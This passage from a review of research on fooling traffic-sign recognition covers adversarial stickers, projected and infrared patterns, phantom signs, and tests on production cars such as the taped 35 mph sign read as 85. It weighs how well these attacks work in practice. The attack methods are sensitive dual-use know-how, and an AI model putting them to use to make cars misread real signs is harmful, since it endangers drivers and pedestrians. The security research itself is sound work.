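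Even the extreme pattern's success depended on the background and the distance. When the sign stood against the sky and the car was close, Faster R-CNN detected it in 48 of 51 frames. Patterns restricted to part of the sign mostly failed.

In the same study, halving an image's resolution and then enlarging it again let Faster R-CNN detect all ten signs whose faint perturbations had been computed for a single image. The same treatment helped much less against one strong pattern optimised over many views, raising detection only from 1 to 8 of 110 images. Lu and colleagues suggested that faint perturbations work through many tiny effects that add up, as in the linear example, while strong ones contain shapes the network recognises. If so, the explanations in the previous section may apply less well to stickers than to invisible noise.

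*ShapeShifter*, in 2018, gave a more convincing demonstration. Chen and colleagues made three altered stop signs, replacing the whole face of each with a printed pattern that changed the red area but left the white lettering intact. They put each one next to a real stop sign in a car park and drove towards the pair from about 61 metres away, at 8 to 24 km/h. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame, but recognised the first altered sign as a stop sign in only 1 of 405 frames, the second in 0 of 445 and the third in 0 of 367. In most frames it detected nothing where the altered sign stood, so this was largely a hiding attack, one that stops the system from reporting a real sign.

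The attack transferred poorly to other detectors. Chen and colleagues tested seven of them on their 15 indoor photographs of each sign. Six found a stop sign in all 15 photographs of the third sign, which the original detector had missed throughout the drive-by test. The other two signs were more effective against some of the detectors. Chen and colleagues also noted that a real car probably wouldn't use their target, a general-purpose model that detects sports balls as well as stop signs.

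The RP2 group adapted its method to object detectors the same year, in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018). The target was YOLO v2, which makes predictions for 1,805 boxes in each image. Suppressing the sign in one box isn't enough, because the sign may still be detected in another. The attack therefore used the highest stop-sign probability in any box as its loss, and reduced it until it fell below the detection threshold. The researchers also moved and rotated the sign at random during optimisation, because their first patterns failed when the sign changed position in the image. They penalised differences between neighbouring pixels rather than the pattern's overall size, which gave smoother patterns that worked from further away.

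The researchers made the patterns with full knowledge of YOLO v2 and without using Faster R-CNN. The table shows how many video frames had no detected stop sign.

| Detector and setting | Poster over the whole sign | Two stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 210 of 247 (85.0%) |
| YOLO v2, outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
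| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 84 of 209 (40.2%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

Outdoors, against an unfamiliar detector, the stickers hid the sign in fewer than one in five frames. The videos also began only 9 metres from the sign, which a car at 50 km/h covers in two-thirds of a second. A car that had detected the sign at 50 metres would have had about three seconds to respond before reaching the videos' starting point.

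The same study tested an appearing attack, which makes the system report a sign that isn't there. Several printed stickers on an office wall and a cupboard made YOLO v2 report stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The camera was within 3 metres, and the attacker again knew the model. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) tested both kinds of attack on straight roads and at crossroads, and at angles of up to 60°.

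Lu and colleagues were thus right that RP2's original signs didn't threaten detectors, but other physical patterns could, contrary to their suspicion. It was still difficult to fool a detector that the attacker didn't know, such as one in a production car.

### Patterns at the edge of the sign

More recently, researchers have tried to make the patterns less noticeable or easier to reuse. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) proposes stickers that work on many signs, so the attacker doesn't have to design a new pattern for each one.

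Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, put the pattern in a thin ring around the edge of the sign. They reasoned that drivers look at the number or symbol in the middle, where the stickers went in most earlier attacks. A neural network generates the ring, and its loss includes penalties for colours and textures that don't match the sign. The ring covers less than 10% of the image on average.

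The attack's reported success rate of about 90% was measured on altered image files. Ji and colleagues tested four classifiers whose inner workings they fully knew, using 265 pictures of 53 sign types, and the best success rates ranged from 80.1% to 91.95%. For the physical test, they printed the altered signs on A4 paper, took 18 photographs of each sign type from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away and up to 15° to the side, and cropped the photographs before classifying them. The classifier the patterns were made for misclassified the signs in 78.3% of cases, and three others did so in 43.3%, 46.7% and 51.7%. All four classified the unaltered prints correctly.

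The attack transferred fairly well for such a small pattern, but Ji and colleagues had chosen the examples that transferred best. The distances were also short. If the printed sign filled the width of the page, 1.5 metres would correspond to about 4 metres from a sign 0.6 metres wide. Success fell with distance even within that range, and a thin ring would be among the first details to disappear further away. The test resembles the one Lu and colleagues ran in 2017, and it leaves their question about longer distances open.

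### Light instead of stickers

Light can alter a sign's appearance without leaving anything on its surface, so there may be no trace of an attack afterwards. An attacker can also switch the light on for one car and off for the next. But other light falling on the sign can weaken the effect, so each method works only in certain conditions.

**Projection.** A projector throws the pattern onto the sign. The best-known example is SLAP, short for Short-Lived Adversarial Perturbations. A projector can only add light, so sunlight easily washes out the pattern. The attacker needs a clear line of sight to the sign and fairly dim surroundings, and people can see the pattern.

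**Shadow.** A shadow darkens part of the sign, so it needs a strong light source such as the sun. Shadows are common on real signs and rarely look suspicious. Ji and colleagues tested a black-box attack that added simulated shadows to the same 265 image files they had used for their edge patterns. The shadows fooled a ResNet18 classifier about as often as the edge patterns did, but changed pixel values about three times as much on average.

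**Laser.** A visible laser beam adds a bright streak of colour. The attack needs specialised equipment, and anyone looking at the sign may notice the beam.

**Infrared.** Many image sensors respond to near-infrared light, which people can't see, and record it as red, purple or magenta. An infrared-blocking filter prevents this, so the attacker needs to know that the target camera doesn't have one. Earlier infrared attacks often used powerful lasers, which can injure people's eyes.

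Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, replaced the laser with a spinning display made of low-power infrared lights. The lights move so fast that a camera records them as a solid shape, such as a disc, in front of the sign. To people, the display looks almost transparent. The camera's exposure must last at least one full rotation to capture the whole shape. Exposures in bright daylight are too short, so the attack is limited to dusk, night and dim indoor spaces.

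The attackers didn't know the inner workings of any of the 12 models they tested, but they needed to run two of them, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt small, on simulated pictures to find where the display caused the most errors. They didn't use the other ten to prepare the attack. For each combination of sign, shape and distance, they recorded a 30-second video with a fixed camera and counted the misread frames. The table gives the results for some of the models, with a 30-centimetre disc in front of a stop sign.

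| Model | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (used in preparation) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt small (used in preparation) | 40.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 0% | 0.8% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt base | 0% | 0% | 0.03% | 13.3% |
| YOLO11 (detector) | 0% | 43.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Faster R-CNN (detector) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

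The first five models in the table are classifiers trained on GTSRB. The frames in each video show almost the same scene, so a score of 100% means the attack worked in one arrangement, not in hundreds of independent trials. Even so, the attack transferred much better than Chen and colleagues' third sign did in 2018. Most of the models recovered at 5 metres, but a car at 50 km/h covers that distance in 0.36 seconds.

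With the lights off, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt small classified the stop sign correctly in every frame, so the display's physical presence didn't cause their errors. The disc's exact position mattered less at a distance. When Kühr and colleagues deliberately put it where their simulation predicted little effect, ResNet-50 misclassified 1.5% of frames at 5 metres but all of them at 20. So at long range, much of the effect may come from any bright patch in front of a sign that appears small, as with ordinary glare.

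The attack also gave little control over which wrong label the models produced. They most often classified the altered signs as "no vehicles", whichever sign was behind the display. This is less useful to an attacker than choosing a particular speed limit, though the models still misclassify the sign.

Kühr and colleagues then put the camera in a car and drove towards a 30 km/h sign in an indoor car park five times, starting 30 metres away and going no faster than 10 km/h. They used a portable display 15 centimetres across. Seven classifiers misread between 23% and 98% of the frames, depending on the model and the drive, and five of them misread at least 58% in every drive. In a separate stationary test, the researchers fitted an infrared filter to the same type of camera. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt small, which had misread every image without the filter, then read every image correctly.

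## Whether a fooled model means a fooled car

Most tests in the previous section measured model-level success, meaning how often an attack fooled a model on single images. An attack has system-level success only if the car's display shows the wrong symbol, or none, when the sign matters.

Until recently, researchers had little evidence about whether these attacks work on a whole car. Wang and colleagues found six earlier studies in which printed patterns hid real signs or produced false ones in physical tests. Only two included a production car, and each of those tested a single car model, with one run per attack.

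### Thirty attacks on four cars

Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, they list five possible models, one of which is a decoy (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson). Car 1 recognised stop signs but not speed limits, Cars 3 and 4 recognised speed limits but not stop signs, and Car 2 recognised both, so the researchers had five sign-recognition functions to attack.

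Wang and colleagues used three published hiding attacks, each of which had already fooled a detector it wasn't made for. These were the detector version of RP2, the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*, and one from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2022). The code for all three was unavailable, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. Under the original test conditions, two performed about as well as the published versions, and the rebuilt *Seeing isn't Believing* attack did better than the original (84.5% against 60.5%).

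The researchers made every pattern twice, once against YOLO v5 and once against Faster R-CNN. Three attacks, two surrogates and five sign functions gave 30 combinations, and the researchers tested each one three times. They worked on the roof of an empty parking structure on sunny afternoons. In each run, they drove at 5 mph towards a stop sign or a 25 mph sign, starting about 50 metres or more away. An attack succeeded if the car didn't display a stop sign before reaching it or a speed limit sign while passing it. The cars displayed the unaltered signs correctly in every run.

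Two combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. Both successful combinations targeted Car 2's stop-sign function, one using the RP2 pattern made with Faster R-CNN and the other using the *Seeing isn't Believing* pattern made with YOLO v5. The attacks therefore succeeded in 6 of 90 runs, or 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against unfamiliar models. The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, because the original rates came from model outputs on individual images, while Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches to a sign.

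The published success rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. RP2 had the lowest reported rate against unfamiliar models, at 18.9%, yet one of its patterns fooled Car 2 every time. The attack from Jia and colleagues had the highest, at 89.8%, but failed in all 30 runs.

Nobody outside the company knows why Car 2 was so easy to fool. Wang and colleagues suggest that its manufacturer may have tuned the system to avoid false detections, or that the car may run an older model because new research takes years to reach production cars. The first suggestion fits the trade-off between false detections and missed signs described earlier.

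### How long a car remembers a sign

Wang and colleagues then investigated why the attacks failed so often. They parked each car, showed it a roadside sign for one or three seconds, and hid the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the sign's location. If the car had stored a speed limit, the limit appeared on the display as the car passed that spot. The symbol for a stored stop sign stayed on the display until the car had passed.

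Cars 2, 3 and 4 kept the sign in memory in every run, even when they had detected it for only one second and a full minute had gone by, while Car 1 never did. Ordinary object tracking usually drops an object within about three seconds of losing sight of it, but these three cars kept the sign until they had passed its position. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization. The design is sensible because a stop sign still applies when a truck blocks the camera's view of it.

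### Hiding at every moment, appearing at one

Spatial memorization makes hiding attacks harder. If the car detects the sign even once for long enough to store it, the symbol will be on the display when the driver needs it. A hiding attack therefore has to work at every moment when the car could store the sign, while an appearing attack has to work only once, because the car will also store a sign that doesn't exist.

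Suppose an attack fails in every frame from the first half of the approach and works in every frame from the second half. Its model-level success rate is 50% whether it hides a sign or makes one appear. At the system level, the hiding attack always fails and the appearing attack always succeeds.

The general calculation divides the approach into m moments, each just long enough for the car to store a sign:

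m = d ÷ (v × t)

Here d is the distance over which the car can detect the sign, v is the car's speed, and t is the time it needs to store a detection. If hᵢ is the chance of hiding the sign at moment i, and aᵢ is the chance of creating a false one, then:

chance of hiding the sign throughout = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₘ

chance of creating a false sign at least once = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₘ)

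Over ten independent moments, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each moment hides it at all ten in 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of approaches. An attack that makes a false sign appear 10% of the time at each moment succeeds at least once in 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, of approaches, so it is almost twice as likely to fool the car even though its success rate on single images is nine times lower.

These formulas assume that the moments are independent, which isn't realistic. The pattern, the camera and the light hardly change from one moment to the next, so an attack that has just worked will probably work again. If an attack always either succeeded at all ten moments or failed at all ten, the overall rates would be 90% for hiding and 10% for appearing. Real attacks probably fall somewhere between this case and full independence.

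Even if the results in different frames aren't independent, a hiding attack can't succeed overall more often than it does at its worst moment, and an appearing attack can't succeed less often than it does at its best. When Wang and colleagues tested RP2 against the model it was made for, it hid the stop sign in every frame between 25 and 30 metres away, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. If the car needs only one frame to store the sign, the RP2 pattern can hide it in at most 10% of approaches.

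Wang and colleagues used the formulas to estimate system-level success from outdoor tests of printed stop signs on research models. They assumed speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of 0.05 to 1 second, then averaged the results. For unfamiliar models, the table gives the average over six detectors.

| Hiding attack | Known model: frames | Known model: system estimate | Unfamiliar models: frames | Unfamiliar models: system estimate |
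|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| *Fooling the Eyes* | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The estimates also change which attacks look most dangerous. *Seeing isn't Believing* includes a hiding attack and an appearing attack. On a known model, the hiding attack's per-frame success rate was about three times the appearing attack's. At the system level, however, the estimated success rate was 87.6% for the appearing attack and 45.1% for the hiding attack. On unfamiliar models, the gap was wider, at 64.2% against 12.4%. The estimates probably exaggerate this difference because they assume independence.

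### Memory is only part of the explanation

Wang and colleagues argue that spatial memorization may be a major reason why the attacks failed on real cars. They note that their system-level estimate for unfamiliar models, about 13% on average, is much closer to the 6.67% they measured than the published rates are. The results for individual cars support this explanation less.

| Car and sign | Remembered the sign | Attack combinations that worked |
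|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2, 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3, 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Car 1 was the only car without a memory, yet it resisted every attack, and the only car that failed had a memory. Something else must have protected Car 1, which suggests that memory isn't the main protection. One car is too few to show that memory doesn't help, though, and the reasoning in the previous section still holds.

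The simplest possibility is that most of the patterns didn't transfer to the cars' models. In that case, the cars would have detected the altered signs for most of the approach, and memory would have made no difference. Car 1 may also use ordinary tracking or voting, which can cover a few missed frames without storing the sign for a minute. These explanations can't be told apart from the display, which shows only the final result. Repeating the memory test with altered signs, shown briefly at different distances, would show whether each pattern failed at every distance or only at some.

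### Slow cars and few runs

The low speed made the test unusually hard for hiding attacks. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but only 3.7 seconds at 30 mph. If the car needs one second to store a sign, an attack that works 90% of the time at each moment would succeed in about 10% of approaches at the lower speed and 68% at the higher one, again assuming the moments are independent. Some of the 28 failed combinations might therefore work in normal traffic. The two successful ones are more impressive because they hid the sign throughout a very slow approach.

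Three runs are also too few to rule out occasional success. An attack with a true success rate of 63% has about a 5% chance of failing three times in a row (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so zero successes in three runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence. By the same calculation, the combinations that worked in all three runs could have a true rate as low as 37%.

Together, the 84 failed runs are stronger evidence. If all 28 combinations shared one success rate, it would probably be below 4%. But there is no reason they should, and an attacker needs only one combination that works. Wang and colleagues say they couldn't do many more runs because three runs of each sign already took over two hours per car, and the light would have changed during a longer test.

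Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high because it counts every car sold by five brands, including the decoy, as if all of a brand's models used the same system as the one tested. They also tested only on sunny afternoons, so the results are weak evidence of how the systems perform at dusk or in rain.

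The researchers reported their findings to all four manufacturers and agreed not to identify the cars. Anonymity protects drivers of Car 2, but it also prevents other researchers from checking whether the manufacturer has fixed the problem.

### Misread speed limits

Other researchers have made production cars display the wrong speed limit. Wang and colleagues didn't test this kind of attack, and memory affects it differently. If a car keeps its first reading, the attacker has to fool it from far away. If a newer reading replaces the old one, the displayed limit depends on what the car reads in the last few metres before the sign.

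In an early example, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the automotive supplier Harman attacked a car without access to its inner workings. They used their own classifiers to make about 1,500 altered speed limit signs, with grey patterns that could pass for wear. They displayed the signs on a television, photographed the screen from different angles, and tested the photographs on a second classifier. About 100 signs fooled it in more than 90% of views. The researchers chose some of these by hand and printed them at full size.

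Morgulis and colleagues tested printed signs on a track, with the car travelling at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the signs fooled the car, and those signs did so on almost every lap. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the car reported the speed limit they wanted or if its sign recognition unexpectedly froze for about a minute. They counted it as a failure if the car ignored the sign, although Wang and colleagues would have called that a successful hiding attack.

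The 40% applies only to signs that had passed a strict selection, so a typical altered sign would do much worse. But the selection didn't require the target car, so a real attacker could follow the same procedure and print only the most promising signs.

In the best-known case, the security company McAfee reported in February 2020 that two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, had read an altered 35 mph sign as 85. Both used a Mobileye camera system with the EyeQ3 chip. The researchers began with four stickers designed to fool their own classifier, then removed stickers until only one piece of black tape was left. The tape was about two inches long and extended the middle bar of the 3.

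McAfee also showed that the mistake could affect the car's speed. When the driver double-tapped a lever to switch on the cruise control, the car set its target speed to the limit it had read and began to accelerate towards 85 mph. The driver braked well before the car reached that speed. The acceleration seemed to happen only when the driver first switched on the cruise control this way. A 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera didn't misread the sign, though McAfee tested it only briefly.

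McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about the problem in the autumn of 2019. Tesla acknowledged the findings but said it wouldn't fix the problem in that generation of hardware (MIT Technology Review, *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour*, 2020). Mobileye didn't consider the altered sign an attack and suggested that a person would also read it as 85. Mobileye also told Bloomberg that the system was built to assist a human driver, and that autonomous vehicles would combine cameras with other sources such as maps (Beene, *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*, 2020).

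Mobileye's first point raises the problem of the repainted sign discussed earlier. If the tape makes the 3 look like an 8, "85" is a reasonable reading. McAfee had already said that many people who saw the sign didn't notice any alteration. That doesn't show which number they read, so the dispute is hard to settle. In any case, a driver who knows the road would find 85 mph implausible, and a map could let the car make the same check.

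The company's second point is fair for a car with an attentive driver, as the McAfee test showed, but it is less reassuring when the driver isn't paying attention. Steve Povolny, who led the McAfee team, told Beene that attackers were unlikely to use the method before cars became truly autonomous.

In 2022, Jia and colleagues reported that hiding and misreading attacks on a speed limit 40 sign had worked against an unnamed 2021 car. They ran each attack only once, so the result shows that the attacks can work on that car but not how often. The rebuilt hiding attack failed on four other cars, which suggests that the original success depended on the particular car or setup.

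### Signs that aren't there

Production cars have been more vulnerable to false signs, as we would expect from the argument about memory. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) fooled driver-assistance systems with "phantoms", which are ordinary images of objects shown on a screen or projected onto a surface. A phantom isn't an adversarial example, because nobody has to optimise it against a model. The camera software correctly recognises a picture of a stop sign, but the car then treats it as a real one.

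A Tesla Model X running Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, stopped in the middle of the road when researchers inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard. It also braked for a projected pedestrian. A Mobileye 630, a separate driver-assistance unit, gave false notifications in response to signs shown on a billboard and by a projector.

Nassi and colleagues say that the Tesla stopped for a phantom stop sign that was visible for only 125 milliseconds. Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”* instead gives 125 milliseconds as the threshold for the Mobileye unit and 400 for the Tesla. Even in 400 milliseconds, a car travelling at 60 km/h covers less than 7 metres, and a driver could easily miss the image.

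Nassi and colleagues emailed Tesla and Mobileye several times about their findings. The researchers suspect that Tesla's system follows a "better safe than sorry" policy, reacting to an object that the camera detects even if no other sensor does. Such a policy is hard to avoid for signs, since radar and ultrasonic sensors can't read them.

A phantom shows the driver a recognisable sign, at least for a moment. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to create false signs that people wouldn't recognise. They used an image generator to make pictures that resemble logos or street art, and optimised them until YOLO v5 detected a traffic sign. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought that one of their pictures contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign.

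The researchers then tested the pictures on two anonymised production cars on a sunny afternoon. They drove past each picture ten times and moved the car away between runs to clear its memory. They tried positions straight ahead and to the side. The cars displayed either a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" warning in 97% of runs.

This is much higher than the 6.67% success rate of the hiding attacks. Memory probably explains some of the difference, since each picture had to fool the car only once per run. The experiments can't show how much, because the attacks, cars and signs were all different, and the newer patterns also transferred better between research models. Averaged over eight detectors, one of the newer false stop signs succeeded in 82.7% of simulated images, compared with 17.0% for the appearing attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*.

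### From the display to the road

Apart from the Tesla demonstrations, most of the production-car tests recorded the system's output but not how the car moved. Researchers have mostly studied how recognition errors affect driving in simulators, where a car can run a stop sign without hurting anyone.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether published hiding attacks would make an automated car fail to stop at a stop sign. All five researchers later worked on the study of the four production cars. They printed full-sized altered stop signs, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often different detectors found them at each distance. They then put a normal stop sign in a driving simulator and randomly deleted detections to match the measured rates. The simulated car also had an object tracker,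 a route planner and speed control.

The tests covered five combinations of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. The attacks hid the sign in about 45% of frames on average, but the car never crossed the stop line.

At 30 mph, the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop, so a hiding attack had to make it lose the sign before it got that close. One attack on YOLO v3 worked well at longer distances, but the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker kept the sign in memory and the car braked in time. The simulated car had only ordinary tracking, not the minute-long memory of Cars 2 to 4, which makes it more plausible that tracking also protected Car 1.

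Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned two of the attacks to work between the point where the detector normally first finds the sign and the point where the car must start braking. They also matched the sign sizes used in optimisation to those a camera sees as a car approaches, which are mostly small. Earlier attacks had given large and small sizes equal weight. On average, these changes raised the share of runs in which the car crossed the line by about 70 percentage points. Against YOLO v5, the redesigned attack caused violations in 10% of runs at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph, although the 25 mph result needed a further adjustment. In all of these tests, the attacker knew the detector's inner workings.

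Wang and colleagues also didn't account for braking distance when they scored the four production cars. They counted a hiding attack as a failure if the stop sign appeared on the display at any time before the car reached it. At 30 mph, a symbol that appears 5 metres before the sign comes too late for the car to stop, and probably too late to help a driver who hasn't seen the sign. An attack could therefore fail by their measure and still cause a violation. For a stop sign, the memory formulas should cover only the distance before the car has to brake, so a hiding attack needs to work for less time.

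One of the original attacks also caused violations in the simulator when the car was set to brake more gently and so had to react earlier. At 35 mph, it did so in 20% to 50% of runs, depending on the tracker's settings. The simulation may make hiding a sign look harder than it is, because it deleted each detection independently. A tracker drops a sign only after several misses in a row. On a real road, the same pattern and light affect neighbouring frames, so consecutive misses are more likely.

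False signs, by contrast, can make the car brake when it shouldn't. In another simulator, Ma and colleagues' false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while three versions of earlier appearing attacks never made it stop. At least one of those fooled the detector only once the car was about 15 metres away, too late to influence its decision, whereas the new pattern worked from 30 metres. An appearing attack may need to fool the detector only briefly, but it has to do so early enough for the car to act.

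## Mud, snow, stickers and wear on the sign itself

Signs also become hard to read without any attacker. Sunlight fades their colours, and mud, snow, stickers and overgrown branches cause occlusion, in which something opaque or translucent covers part of the sign. The position of the covered area matters at least as much as its size.

### One stroke of one digit

An 80 km/h sign might be 60 centimetres across, with digits 20 centimetres high and strokes 3 centimetres thick. If we simplify the 8 to straight strokes, as on a digital clock, it has three horizontal bars and four short uprights. The table shows which digits still match the visible strokes when something hides part of the sign.

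| Hidden part | Share of the sign's face | First digits that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Upper right upright of the 8 | 0.6% | 6, 8 |
| Both left uprights of the 8 | 1.2% | 3, 8, 9 |
| Everything below the digits | 29% | 8 |

Snow could cover the bottom 29% of this sign without covering the number, but a patch one-fiftieth of that size makes it impossible to tell an 80 from a 60.

The colour of the cover matters too. White snow on the upper right upright blends into the sign's white background, so the 8 becomes a 6 with no visible trace of the missing stroke. Snow on both left uprights leaves a 3. Dark mud does less harm on the strokes, which are already dark, but it can add false ones. Mud in the gaps on the left of a 3 makes an 8, much as McAfee's black tape did.

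In the earlier camera example, a 3-centimetre stroke is 6 pixels wide at 10 metres but just over one pixel wide at 50 metres. If snow covers the stroke, even close views don't help, because the stroke is missing from every frame and voting over frames can't restore it.

A stop sign has more cues to identify it. It is octagonal and red and carries a word, so snow that hides the word still leaves the shape and colour. But the extra cues help only if the model uses them. Temel, Chen and AlRegib (2019), in *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions*, removed the colour from videos of Belgian streets and ran two detectors on them. One found almost no signs, while the other found only about 10% fewer than before. The first evidently relied on colour, and would probably also do poorly on badly faded signs.

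In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Noe, Nguyen and colleagues compared the effects of covering the same share of a sign in different places. They hid parts of 30 UK signs behind plain rectangles, which were either placed at random or extended up from the bottom edge. GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, described each sign, and an AI judge scored the descriptions from 0 to 10. As the covered share rose to half, scores fell faster with the randomly placed rectangles. Those extending from the bottom left the upper part of the sign visible, where the important text and symbols often were. On one no-stopping sign, the hours, "8–20", stayed visible until about 70% of the sign was covered.

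Across both kinds of rectangle, 60% of descriptions scored above 7 when the sign was clear, 44% when a fifth of it was hidden, and 28% when half was. With 70% or more hidden, 5% to 9% did. These percentages are weak evidence about cars, because GPT-4o isn't a dedicated sign reader and often did poorly even on clear signs. The difference between the two kinds of cover is more informative.

Software also has difficulty judging how much of a sign is covered. The best occlusion model that Lazar and colleagues tested correctly classified only 36% of the signs labelled as three-quarters covered, often because neighbouring categories looked so similar. On the simpler task of judging whether a sign's face was readable, their system correctly identified 93% of the readable signs and 90% of the unreadable ones.

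### Simulated damage

The largest controlled tests use two related sets of images, CURE-TSR and CURE-TSD. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology added damage to clean video with visual-effects software, so they could change one thing at a time. The 12 kinds of damage include rain, snowfall, shadow, blur and a dirty lens, each at five levels of severity that the researchers set by eye. Level 1 doesn't affect how well people can see the signs, level 3 makes small and distant signs hard to see, and level 5 makes them nearly invisible.

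The CURE-TSR dataset contains more than two million cropped pictures of 14 sign types, taken from real streets and a driving simulator. In *CURE-TSR*, Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) trained seven simple classifiers on 7,292 undamaged real pictures and tested them on 3,334 pictures for each kind and level of damage, or 200,040 in total. At the highest level of damage, blur and overexposure each reduced every classifier's accuracy by at least 27%. Darkening reduced accuracy by only a few per cent, because the software adjusted the brightness before classifying the picture.

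Codec errors, which are video compression faults that shift parts of the picture, reduced accuracy the most, by at least 30% even at level 1. Temel and colleagues concluded that damage hurts recognition most when it removes or displaces the shapes on a sign. Position also mattered in their dirty-lens test. Adding more dirt didn't always reduce accuracy, because the new dirt often landed elsewhere in the image.

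CURE-TSD uses whole video frames, so it tests whether a system can both find and identify signs. The 2019 study used 274,500 frames to test the two best entries from a competition. The table gives their recall (the share of real signs they detected), averaged over all five levels.

| Simulated condition | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| No added damage | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Striped shadow | 0.23 | 0.06 |
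| Snowfall | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Dirty lens | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Rain | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Colour removed | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Across all 12 conditions, the detectors' average recall fell by 68%, but they had already missed 71% and 93% of the signs in the undamaged videos. The second detector looks robust mainly because its recall was already so low. The results are useful for comparing kinds of damage, but not for estimating how much recall a modern car would lose.

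Kaur, Karmakar and Imran (2026) got much better results on CURE-TSR in *Filtering-out poor-quality images for data preparation*, using a small neural network that, unlike the 2017 classifiers, had trained on damaged pictures. It scored 94.2% with a dirty lens, 92.6% in rain and 86.9% with blur, but only 0.7% in snow, far below the 7% expected from guessing among 14 sign types. The snow score rose to 95.1% when the researchers discarded the worst pictures, although they had kept about 80% of the snow pictures used to set the cut-off. Discarding a fifth of the pictures can't explain such a large rise, so the 0.7% probably reflects a fault in the experiment.

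None of the 12 conditions puts dirt or snow on the sign itself. The snow condition adds falling flakes and a white glow to the whole picture, and the dirt condition puts dirt on the lens. A companion paper, *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (2019), shows simulated and real scenes together to demonstrate that they look alike, but pictures that look alike to a person can still affect a network differently.

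Lazar and colleagues' system, which uses lidar as well as cameras, missed 0.27% of signs in heavy snow and 0.52% in clear weather. Falling snow evidently didn't stop it from finding signs, but the figures don't show whether it could read a number under a layer of snow.

### Photographs of real damage

In *Training A Neural Network For Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification*, Gimaletdinova, Akpaeva and colleagues (2025) measured how real obstructions affect sign recognition. Volunteers took 5,746 photographs of signs in city streets, many of them partly hidden by trees, billboards and other objects. The researchers trained YOLO11x, a recent YOLO model, on 11,000 pictures of fully visible signs. It correctly classified 95% of visible signs but only 64% of covered ones, and was especially inaccurate when more than 50% to 60% of the sign was hidden. Two other networks correctly classified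 56% and 52% of covered signs.

Models trained on signs with artificial squares and stripes pasted over them still scored only between 55% and 82% on real covered signs. When the training pictures included real covered signs, one network reached 96% and another 99%. Much of the original drop in accuracy therefore seems to have come from the models' unfamiliarity with real obstructions, because the pictures still contained enough information to identify the signs.

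However, the researchers used only 12 sign types for most of this work, and just one was a speed limit. These tests therefore didn't measure whether the networks could distinguish a partly covered 80 from a 30 or a 60, where a small obstruction matters most. A network can score 99% on such a test by recognising a sign's general appearance.

Gimaletdinova and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Abdul Mannan and colleagues, which combined field photographs with GTSRB pictures and included real and artificial obstructions. Its method had a recall of 0.79, and 81% of its identifications were correct. Both figures are far below the 99% scores on ordinary GTSRB pictures, but they are averages over visible and hidden signs, so they don't show how quickly accuracy falls as more of the sign is covered.

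Current detectors can still fail on covered signs. In one street scene in *Squeeze-Aware-YOLO* (2026), YOLOv8 and YOLOv10 missed a sign behind tree branches, YOLOv11 detected it incorrectly, and a fourth model found it with low confidence. The paper's own model detected it confidently. This is one picture from a paper promoting a new detector, so it shows that the problem persists but not how common it is.

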